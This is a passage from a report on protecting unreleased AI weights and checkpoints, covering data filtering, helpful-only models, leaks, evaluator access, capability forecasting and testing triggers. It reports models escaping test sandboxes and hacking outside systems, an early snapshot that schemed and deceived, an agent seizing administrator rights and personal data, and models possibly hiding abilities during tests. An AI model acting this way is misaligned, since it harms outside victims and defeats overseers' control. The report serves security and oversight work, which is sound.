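They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. Because the models had received no formal instruction tuning, this is good evidence that filtering can protect a checkpoint from before post-training, though O'Brien and colleagues tested finished base models, not copies from the middle of the run. The filter also has to cover the specialised data used near the end of training, as theirs did, or late checkpoints would learn what was filtered out earlier.

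Ten thousand steps cover 305 million tokens, only 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion on which the models trained. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of that length costs about $50. They treat it as enough to reverse the filter's effect, provided that the attacker has a suitable dataset.

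A frontier model would cost more, because each training step takes more computation. Training uses roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for a model with one trillion parameters:

6 × 10¹² parameters × 3.05 × 10⁸ tokens ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

This would cost about $6,000 at the chip speed and the price of $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Larger models may need more tokens to recover what the filter removed, and nobody has published the experiment at this scale. But even a hundred times as many tokens would cost $600,000, which is within the budget of the attacker in OpenAI's study.

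Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery directly in models that work with proteins instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The largest models lost the most ability on viral proteins, and all of them kept their ability on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. In the most expensive case, this training took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. By the same rule, it used less than half a per cent of the computation used to pretrain the model.

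Filtering individual tokens out of the training signal may work better than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, compared with about one-thirtieth for whole-document filtering. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and it was ten times as resistant to harmful training as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. This is encouraging for large runs, but medicine is a much broader field than weapons research, and the models were tiny by frontier standards.

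Filtering can also make no visible difference. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology in its pretraining data, and found similar scores on biology tests. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that results depend on how a developer filters. A developer therefore cannot assume that filtering the data has made a checkpoint safe to lose. The developer has to test the checkpoint, and preferably try to train the missing knowledge back in.

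A thief can also supply missing knowledge without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models answered well. One post-training defence blocked this on its own, but no combination of defences they tested withstood further training and supplied text together. The gain to the thief may still be smaller than the test suggests, because a person could look up the same text.

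Cybersecurity material is harder to filter, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use material would make a model much less useful, and that models can infer dangerous information from harmless sources. Filtering could therefore reduce the biological risk of losing some checkpoints without making them less useful for cyberattacks.

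Another approach keeps the dangerous knowledge but confines it to separate modules within the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which an 800-million-parameter model had a 49-million-parameter module for each of four dual-use subjects, including virology. A developer could leave the modules out of the public version and give them to trusted users. This helps less with checkpoints, because training produces the modules together with the rest of the model, and a thief who takes a full checkpoint gets all of them unless the developer stores them separately.

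### Who benefits when the safeguards are missing

Refusals and filters may be the only safeguards against harmful answers when someone can send the model questions but cannot copy its weights. An employee, contractor or outside tester with ordinary access cannot retrain the model. If that person asks the released version for help with an attack, the model may refuse, a filter may block the answer, and the account may attract attention. If the same person has access to a version without refusals through an unmonitored interface, the first harmful question may get a full answer.

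An attacker with a stolen login is in the same position. Limits on outgoing data do not help here because answers are so small. Even the strict hourly cap in RAND's example, 400 KB, would let out roughly 65,000 words of answers.

Developers nevertheless have good reason to make helpful-only models. When a model refuses a test question, its developer learns nothing about whether it could have answered. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the biological threat questions and the altered version beat the experts, so a developer that tested only the released version would have badly underestimated the model's ability. In its review, METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. Wallace and colleagues also used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version by rewording harmful requests or splitting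 them into innocent-looking parts.

A helpful-only model is sensitive from the day the developer makes it. If it comes from late in post-training, it has nearly all of the finished model's ability, and using it takes no machine learning skill. A state that stole it instead of the finished model would save only the modest effort of removing refusals, but an insider or someone with a stolen password would gain much more. The strongest reason to restrict these models is therefore that people can query them, so the restrictions have to cover the interface as well as the model file.

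The developer can restore some of the missing protection by applying filters and account monitoring to helpful-only models too, although testers who study dangerous abilities will need exceptions from the filters. The Frontier Model Forum also lists user verification and tiered access among its members' controls. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, includes vetting staff for access to sensitive AI capabilities in its agenda. Vetting suits this threat well because the person who misuses a helpful-only model may have authorized access to it.

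Refusals might make a real difference only against unskilled thieves. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may currently lack the ability to retrain a language model. Such a thief might manage to run a stolen release version but find that it refuses harmful requests. This protection lasts only while the thief keeps the copy private. Once the weights circulate, someone with more skill can remove the refusals and share the result, as has happened with many open-weight models. A raw pretraining checkpoint would also be of little use to unskilled thieves, because it does not reliably follow instructions. The most dangerous copy to lose to them is the helpful-only model, which they could use without further training.

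### How early snapshots behave

A model without complete safety training may also behave harmfully without any tampering, and this risk does not fall steadily as training proceeds. The untampered base version of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, scored 0.31 on Hossain and colleagues' harmfulness scale, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.64. The base version probably scored lower because it was bad at following instructions. Checkpoints are likely to be most harmful after the model has learned to follow instructions but before its developer has finished training it to refuse harmful ones.

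Anthropic described such a case in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing and safety report published with the model in May 2025. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying the snapshot, even within Anthropic. Anthropic also found that early snapshots followed harmful instructions too readily, and reported that later training largely fixed this problem before release.

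This kind of misbehaviour adds little to what a thief gains, since a thief would rather have a model that follows instructions. The developer bears most of the risk, because its own staff run the snapshot, often with access to code and internal tools. The remedy is to contain the snapshot from the first time staff run it. Good results from the release version are no evidence that earlier snapshots were safe to use, so the developer has to test the copies its staff run.

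## Have unreleased models leaked or caused harm?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of closed weights, which are model weights the developer keeps private. It adds that leading AI companies had suffered other breaches, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

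No confirmed theft appears to have come to light since then. In May 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, illustrated model theft with OpenAI's claim that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This practice, called distillation, imitates a model's behaviour through its interface without taking its weights. In October, the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #192*, attributed most of the important recent hacks to security testers and well-meaning hackers, who had done no major damage.

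A theft could still have happened without the public hearing of it. Suppose p is the chance, before looking at any reports, that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and q is the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. After hearing of none, the chance that a theft has happened is:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If there is a 10 per cent chance that an unreleased model has been stolen, and a 20 per cent chance that such a theft would be publicly reported, the lack of reports lowers the estimated chance of a theft only to about 8 per cent. If the chance of a report were 90 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the chance of a report is probably low. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and a state or rival with a stolen model has good reason to keep quiet.

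Developers may also notice a theft and not announce it. Hurel and colleagues point out that no comprehensive system yet exists for publicly reporting the misuse and exploitation of models. Developers can also be slow to disclose incidents. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet. The model then posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite instructions to keep them private.

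### Weights that got out

In at least two leaks of model weights, someone shared a copy that the developer had given out. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, caused by human and technical errors and made worse by inadequate protection.

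In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 35 GB, so one person could easily have carried it off on a laptop.

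In July 2024, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B circulated online about a day before its launch. It is unclear how the copy leaked. People shared it even though the file would have been about 810 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

None of the leaks could be undone, because hosting sites can take a model down but, as Bengio and colleagues note, anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or upload it elsewhere. The known harm is small, though, and nobody seems to have traced a serious attack to any of the three. Mistral had moved on from the leaked model, and the Llama 3.1 405B leak gave the public the weights only a day before Meta published them itself.

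That these leaks did little harm is weak evidence that losing a current frontier checkpoint would also do little harm. They became known because someone shared the files openly. A thief who wanted to use a model privately would have left no such trace, and would probably have chosen a more valuable model. The leaks do show that a developer loses control of its weights once it sends them to other organisations, even ones it has approved.

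### Access without the weights

Outsiders can also use an unreleased model without obtaining a copy. In early 2025, an employee of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, left a working access key in code on GitHub. In May, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key gave access to at least 60 models, including unreleased versions of Grok. The security firm GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

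In April 2026, people used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission through a vendor's environment, which Anthropic can't monitor as closely as its own systems. Anthropic had been planning to give access first to a small group of customers because of the model's hacking ability.

Nobody has publicly linked either episode to an attack. A developer can end this kind of access by cancelling a key or closing an account, which makes it much easier to contain than a weight leak. But cancellation cannot undo an attack the model has already helped with or recover answers someone has saved to train another model. Cancellation also depends on someone acting on the warning, which in xAI's case took almost two months.

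A leak at Anthropic in March 2026 was less serious because it did not include a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) traced it to a content management system that made uploaded files public by default, which exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. In draft announcements among them, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, described it as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, and laid out a plan for early customer access.

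The drafts could still have helped a thief. They identified a model worth stealing, confirmed that a finished copy existed, and indicated that people outside Anthropic would soon be able to use it. Internal messages can also help a thief. thezvi reports that security testers reached Anthropic's workplace messaging system, Slack, through vulnerabilities in third-party software. Attackers who read such messages might learn who can access the weights and which systems store them, but they would still have to get past the controls on the weights.

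### When the model does the damage

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which held answers to the test. At least one was unreleased, and OpenAI had removed the models' usual guardrails. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

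The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer gives any of them access to it, and that an isolated test environment can fail to contain the model. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A developer that tests for hacking ability therefore has to assume that the model may try to hack the test environment too.

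A model's escape to the internet does not show that anyone can steal its weights. An attack only requires commands to leave the developer's network, and a cap on outgoing data that would stop a copy of the weights could still let the commands through. But an unknown route to the internet could also be used to steal data, so the people who guard the weights have reason to take such an escape seriously.

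OpenAI may not have been legally obliged to report the incident. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, argued that the attack would seemingly not be reportable under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. The victim noticed the attack and spoke up first. If someone quietly stole a model's weights, the developer would be the only victim, so there would be no outside company to report it.

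### Testers, contractors and early customers

People outside a developer usually use its model before launch. Hurel and colleagues explain that outside evaluators typically test development checkpoints to find dangerous abilities or gaps in safety training before users can reach them. These checkpoints can be stronger than the released product. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic gave METR an early version of one model that was better at AI research and development than the version it later released.

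Each outside organisation adds staff, accounts and computers that an attacker might target. Hurel and colleagues single out stolen credentials and accounts that stay open after the work ends, because either can turn approved access into unapproved access. In August 2025, for example, attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot supplied by Salesloft and used them to take large amounts of customer data from Salesforce. The theft did not involve a frontier model, but an evaluator's account could be misused in the same way.

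Contractors without access to a model can still leak information about how it was trained. In July 2025, Business Insider found that an Anthropic contractor had left guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning in a publicly accessible folder. It found no evidence of malicious use. Such guidance could help a competitor imitate part of the developer's process, but it is much less useful than a checkpoint.

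Evaluators can also create a containment problem by setting up a test badly. In August 2026, Meta said that Irregular, which runs Meta's cybersecurity tests, had accidentally given a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Pardesi and Dey cite a report in The Information that the model altered that company's internal environment. Irregular said that the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that it involved neither an escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) nor a sophisticated attack.

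Four Anthropic models reached real outside systems during tests run with a partner, according to UA.News' *Anthropic зупинила навчання ШІ-моделі більш ніж на місяць*, a Ukrainian summary of a Channel NewsAsia report on Anthropic's stock market filing. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One of the models, an early version, kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator rights, collected more credentials, changed system settings and obtained one person's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinated with each other.

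The test environments at Meta and Anthropic were connected to the internet by mistake, which a check before the test would have caught, whereas OpenAI's model got through a barrier that was meant to hold. Developers therefore need to check both an evaluator's set-up and the strength of the isolation, especially as the sessions at Anthropic ran for hours without anyone stopping them.

### How much should an evaluator see?

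Refusing outside access before release would avoid these problems but leave dangerous abilities undiscovered until the public had the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of access between no access and complete openness. The levels also cover how much the developer tells evaluators about the model's training and safeguards.

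| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Benefit to the test | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Finds many dangerous abilities and weaknesses in safeguards | Harmful answers; distillation |
| AL2, grey-box | See the probabilities behind the answers and some internal activity; fine-tune the model on chosen data | Gives more precise estimates and brings out hidden abilities | Details of the model's design; ways around its safeguards |
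| AL3, white-box | Examine and change the model's internal activity; fine-tune it with custom training objectives | Probably gives the most accurate assessment | Reverse engineering, possibly of the weights |

Deeper access mainly helps by reducing false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. A black-box tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible questions, so the result depends heavily on how well those questions bring out what the model can do. Testers who can see the model's internal activity can find behaviour that its answers don't reveal.

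AL2 is enough for an evaluator to work out one part of the model's design, its internal width. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In the usual design, it calculates these scores by multiplying a list of d internal numbers by a fixed matrix, where d is the width. The lists of scores therefore vary in at most d independent directions, however many questions the evaluator asks. If d is 8,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an evaluator who collects somewhat more than 8,000 full lists can count the directions and recover d. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others on attacks of this kind. The width is a trade secret, but knowing it is far from enough to produce a usable copy of the model.

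These levels rank access by how far an evaluator can see inside the model, not by how dangerous the access is. Charnock and colleagues list intermediate checkpoints and helpful-only models under black-box access, the shallowest kind, though they acknowledge that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. A developer that reserves its strictest controls for white-box access would leave that risk unaddressed.

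Longer testing is more rigorous but exposes the model for longer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time mostly rely on existing methods and find the more obvious problems. Four weeks would let them design new tests and repeat failed ones, but their accounts would stay open longer, and the developer might change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it ships.

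Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of what each evaluator does, and access only to what the job requires. Evaluators could also work on the developer's premises, or use some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Other industries use many of these controls, but that is only indirect evidence that they would stop a capable attacker from stealing a frontier model. Some of the software for private access also needs to become more efficient before developers can rely on it at scale.

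Hurel and colleagues matched kinds of access to threats with the help of 39 experts, and they caution that some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project. Hurel and colleagues' version of AL3 includes the model's weights, which few tests should require if an interface can provide the same measurements. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would have prevented the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu, because both developers had let copies leave their control. It would not have prevented the break-ins during testing. Preventing those requires a secure test environment and someone watching the model while it runs.

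## Can a developer tell during training that a model has become dangerous?

A developer can forecast fairly well how good a model will be overall, but not when it will gain a particular dangerous ability. Before a large training run starts, the developer can forecast its results from small runs. During training, the developer can test intermediate checkpoints and compare the new model with its previous one to see whether the new model has passed a level of ability that has already been tested thoroughly.

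### Forecasts from smaller runs

To make a forecast, a developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their results and extends it to the compute of the planned run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company accurately predicted its final loss from models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute. The company also predicted results on part of HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, from models that had used up to 1,000 times less. If cost is proportional to compute, a run with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would have cost about $78,000.

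The HumanEval forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, because OpenAI could not estimate very low success rates in small models. GPT-4 also did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. OpenAI warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was a task on which larger earlier models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did well.

Loss changes smoothly because it is an average over a huge number of predictions, but a task score can jump because many tasks need a series of correct steps. If a task has ten steps and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from 3 to 35 per cent. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability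 the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one.

Researchers disagree about how often such problems spoil a forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. The trend also depended on details of the set-up. One test of everyday knowledge had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that used the same training text.

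Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by predicting scores directly from compute. These Apple researchers fitted the same type of curve to each of 12 benchmarks:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and C is the training compute. A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. The team then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, but by 5.6 points on the GSM8K maths questions.

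The difference between the two studies is probably due in part to their different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks, kept the training method nearly constant, and fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Frontier developers usually change their data and methods as well as the size of the run. A model that has not yet acquired a dangerous ability may also score no better than chance on tests of it, which would leave this method with no data to fit.

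Forecasts also get worse as the gap in compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that forecasts of maths scores were reliable only if they included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For a $100 million run, that would mean a trial costing about $1 million. A trial within a factor of 6.7 of the full run's compute would cost about $15 million. Forecasting may add less than this to a developer's costs, since developers already run many trials to choose their data and settings.

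A developer can also use the early part of the main run as the trial for forecasting a model's final performance. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They fed expert solutions into each checkpoint and measured how closely its predictions matched the expert's next token, since a model may be able to follow a solution before it can produce one. Using checkpoints from the first 6 per cent of the run, they predicted final scores on ten multiple-choice tests with an average error of 2.4 points. Forecasts based on loss and on compute were off by 5.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses a neural network trained on the records of public checkpoints, and reports an average error of 2.0 per cent across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 per cent for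 a standard curve.

An average error of 2 points is good, but errors on individual tasks can still be large. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports errors below 10 per cent for over half of tasks and much larger ones for some of the others. Patel and colleagues did not forecast final scores on hard reasoning tests or try their method on tasks in which a model acts through tools, and a developer worried about cyberattacks would need forecasts for both.

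### Tests on intermediate checkpoints

Testing a checkpoint gives more direct evidence. The developer copies the weights to separate machines and tests them while training continues. In a post on LessWrong, Apollo Research points out that this need not delay a release, whereas tests of the final model usually do. Apollo plans to offer such assessments, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point about timing is sound. The main drawbacks are the staff time and compute required, and the exposure that comes with giving outsiders access. To limit this exposure, the developer can run an evaluator's tests itself and return the results. Apollo thinks access through an interface would be more useful, because the evaluator could follow up on anything odd.

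Plain scores understate what a checkpoint can do, so a careful developer also fine-tunes it before testing it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, showed that this can reveal an ability before it appears in ordinary tests. They fine-tuned checkpoints from models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the task of interest, and some that had scored at chance then beat chance. With more fine-tuning examples, the ability appeared in checkpoints from earlier in training.

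The researchers modelled the score as flat until the loss falls below some value E, after which it rises in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the checkpoint's loss, B is the score before the ability appears, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. The team estimated E for different amounts of fine-tuning data, then extended the trend down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning. In some cases, the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear.

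Across four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. But by the Chinchilla formula, the last 0.1 of improvement takes up about four-fifths of a run like Chinchilla's. At worst, the developer would know that an ability would emerge but not whether it would emerge early or late in training. The score after fine-tuning is also important in itself for weight security, because a thief can fine-tune a stolen copy too.

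Thoroughly fine-tuning every checkpoint would take a lot of compute, so developers need a less demanding way to choose which ones to examine. One option is to have each checkpoint try a set of problems many times and count how many it solves at least once. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints that solved more problems this way generally did better after reinforcement learning. However, among the earliest checkpoints, the same one could improve in one reinforcement learning run and not in another, so one failed run does not prove that an ability is out of reach.

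Choosing the checkpoint with the best score before fine-tuning can also miss the one that would score best afterward. *No Second Run* (2026) compared 13 checkpoints from one stage of training before and after fine-tuning. The top-ranked checkpoint fell to third, and the sixth-ranked one rose to first. The paper also notes that scores depend on the test format, which is a reason to try several formats and keep the best result.

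### Comparison with an earlier model

The easiest way for a developer to judge a new checkpoint early is to compare it with a model it has already tested. If the checkpoint does worse than an older model that was clearly below the danger threshold, the developer can presume that the checkpoint is below it too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of 12 developers, describes a rule of this kind at G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that uses another organisation's model as the reference. Anthropic's policy at the time used comparison to decide which training runs to pause. If a model needed stronger security that was not yet in place, Anthropic would compare models still in pretraining with it and pause any that were at least as capable.

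A developer can rule out danger by comparing a new model with its predecessor only until the new model becomes more capable. A run that uses the same methods and five times as much compute as its predecessor will catch up after about a fifth of its pretraining, or sooner if its methods are better. For the rest of the run, the developer knows only that the model is more capable than anything it has tested before. Both models also need to be at the same stage of training, because a raw checkpoint will look weak next to a post-trained model. Developers can make that comparison if they keep old checkpoints.

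An earlier model can also help predict what post-training will add. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested whether the problems that improved in one reinforcement learning run would also improve in another run from the same base model. On one base model, the correlation between the gains in the two runs was 0.37, compared with 0.28 for the best prediction from the base model alone. On the other, the figures were 0.28 and 0.16. Results from an earlier run therefore help a developer slightly when it retrains the same base model. The study did not test whether gains carry over from one base model to the next, which a developer would need to know during a new pretraining run.

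### When to test, and how much margin to leave

Most policies combine different triggers for testing. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR describes, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, required a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed. This measure counts better methods as well as more computing. The policy also required a full assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation, because Anthropic had no good way to measure their effect. Naver, a South Korean developer, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Microsoft runs quick tests during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and repeats them at least every six months. It examines a model more closely if those tests show frontier-level ability.

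A model can become dangerous between tests, so a developer needs to set a warning line below the real threshold. The gap between the two, called a safety buffer, has to be large enough to cover the growth in the model's abilities between tests.

Suppose pretraining takes 120 days at a steady rate, and the developer tests the model each time its total compute doubles, on days 7.5, 15, 30, 60 and 120. The buffer is worth a factor of four, so the warning line is at the ability the model should have with a quarter of the compute it needs to reach the threshold. If the model will reach the threshold on day 96, it crosses the warning line on day 24. The test on day 30 detects this, 66 days before the threshold and with three-quarters of the run remaining. Other cases give more or less notice:

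| Reaches the threshold | Crosses the warning line | Next test | Notice | Share of run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | Day 10 | Day 15 | 25 days | 87.5% |
| Day 62 | Day 15.5 | Day 30 | 32 days | 75% |
| Day 96 | Day 24 | Day 30 | 66 days | 75% |
| Day 120 | Day 30 | Day 30 | 90 days | 75% |

In general, if the buffer is a factor of b and the developer tests each time compute grows by a factor of s, the total compute needed to reach the threshold will be at least b/s times what the model has used when the warning arrives. In this example b/s is 2, so the warning comes at or before the halfway point. If the developer tested only each time compute quadrupled, b/s would be 1, and the warning might not come until the model reached the threshold.

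In practice, the developer would have less notice. If thorough testing takes two weeks, the developer in the day-96 case gets its results on day 44. The buffer also has to cover capabilities the tests missed. Suppose a skilled thief could get as much out of a checkpoint as the developer's tests would find in one trained with twice the compute. The model would then be dangerous to lose from day 48, four days after the results came in. Most of the stronger security controls take longer than four days to install, so the developer would have to pause training or have the controls ready in advance.

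Testing only when compute doubles would also miss much of post-training, which may make a model much better at cyberattacks without doubling its total compute. Tests therefore need to follow stages of development too. Google DeepMind's policy gives the end of a pretraining or post-training run as a possible trigger, and the EU's code of practice lists development stages alongside time, compute and user access.

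### Why "cannot rule out" has become the trigger

Developers more often find that they can no longer show a model is safe than get proof that it is dangerous. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. Earlier policies already reflected this idea. G42 moves to in-depth testing if its first tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability. Anthropic's earlier policy required evidence that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from the model.

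One reason for this standard is that tests saturate. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so testers use substitutes such as written questions and laboratory puzzles. A model that fails these is unlikely to manage the real task, but one that passes may still fail at it, just as the altered gpt-oss model beat experts on written questions but not on laboratory protocols. Once a model passes nearly all the substitutes, developers can no longer use them to rule out danger, even though passing does not show that the model is dangerous.

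Elicitation is also never complete. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) suggests how much a standard score can leave out. Across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, picking the best model for each question reduced errors by 54 per cent on average at the same cost. Also picking the best of repeated answers raised the reduction to 82 per cent. These figures are an upper limit because they assume a perfect judge of which answer is right, though an attacker who can test exploits comes close to having such a judge.

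A low score is also weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test and held back. Apollo Research notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported models reasoning about how their training tasks are graded, and that this seems to increase as training goes on. Such reasoning makes it more plausible that a model hides its abilities, but does not prove it. Intermediate checkpoints may help. The Apollo post tentatively puts the chance at over 50 per cent that covert pursuit of the model's own goals would be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect in the final version. Nobody has yet found a clear case in a real training run.

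### Missed dangers and false alarms

Any trigger a developer chooses can fail in two ways. It may miss a danger and leave a harmful model poorly protected, or it may raise a false alarm and impose strict controls on a model that did not need them. A larger buffer makes missed dangers less likely but false alarms more likely. Better tests can reduce both, but the developer still has to decide what to do when the results are unclear.

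Most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack, who had no say in how the developer protected the model. The developer would also suffer, through lost trade secrets, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, because chips sit idle, research slows and rivals gain an advantage. Customers may also have to wait longer for a useful model.

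A simple calculation shows how this affects the choice of trigger. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of a missed danger and F the cost of a false alarm. Protection is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

p > F / (M + F)

If a missed danger is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model is dangerous passes about 5 per cent. This is close to a "cannot rule out" standard, and it means accepting that most alarms near the threshold will be false. But if nine-tenths of the harm from a missed danger would fall on outsiders and the developer ignores it, the developer would treat a missed danger as only twice as harmful as a false alarm and wait until the probability passed 33 per cent.

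These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a developer's own judgement will tend to favour late protection, even if it tests honestly. Testing costs can add to the bias, because a developer that tests less thoroughly finds fewer reasons to slow down. Apollo Research makes a similar argument about covert misbehaviour, saying that rushed safety teams have little incentive to search for a problem that does not affect the product. For this reason, it wants outside evaluators to examine training runs. These evaluators would lose less from a false alarm, though they would still depend on developers for access and often for their fees.

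## When do developers' frameworks require protection to be in place?

Developers of frontier models publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, that tie stronger protection to more dangerous abilities. A framework can require stronger security for a model's weights before training, when the model crosses a capability threshold, before staff use it, or before its release.

A hypothetical schedule shows how much the choice matters. Suppose pretraining takes 120 days, and from day 96 the model would be dangerous if stolen. Staff start using it on day 180, after post-training, and the developer releases it on day 240. If stronger security starts before training, there is no gap in protection. If the developer tests the model when pretraining ends, gets the results two weeks later and tightens security the same day, a dangerous model has been poorly protected for 38 days. The gap is 84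 days if stronger security starts with internal use, and 144 days if it starts at release.

OpenAI has two frameworks in force, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.3 by the end of May. METR's comparison quotes most other developers' policies as they stood in December 2025. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, has the earliest deadline for protection.

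| Text | What triggers stronger weight security | When it has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High level | A model reaches High | During development, with no stated starting point |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Critical level | A model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | During development, which halts until OpenAI has specified a standard |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Nothing; the controls cover unreleased weights in general | For as long as the weights are unreleased |
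| Anthropic, version 2 | A model reaches a capability threshold | Once Anthropic finds this, with interim measures allowed |
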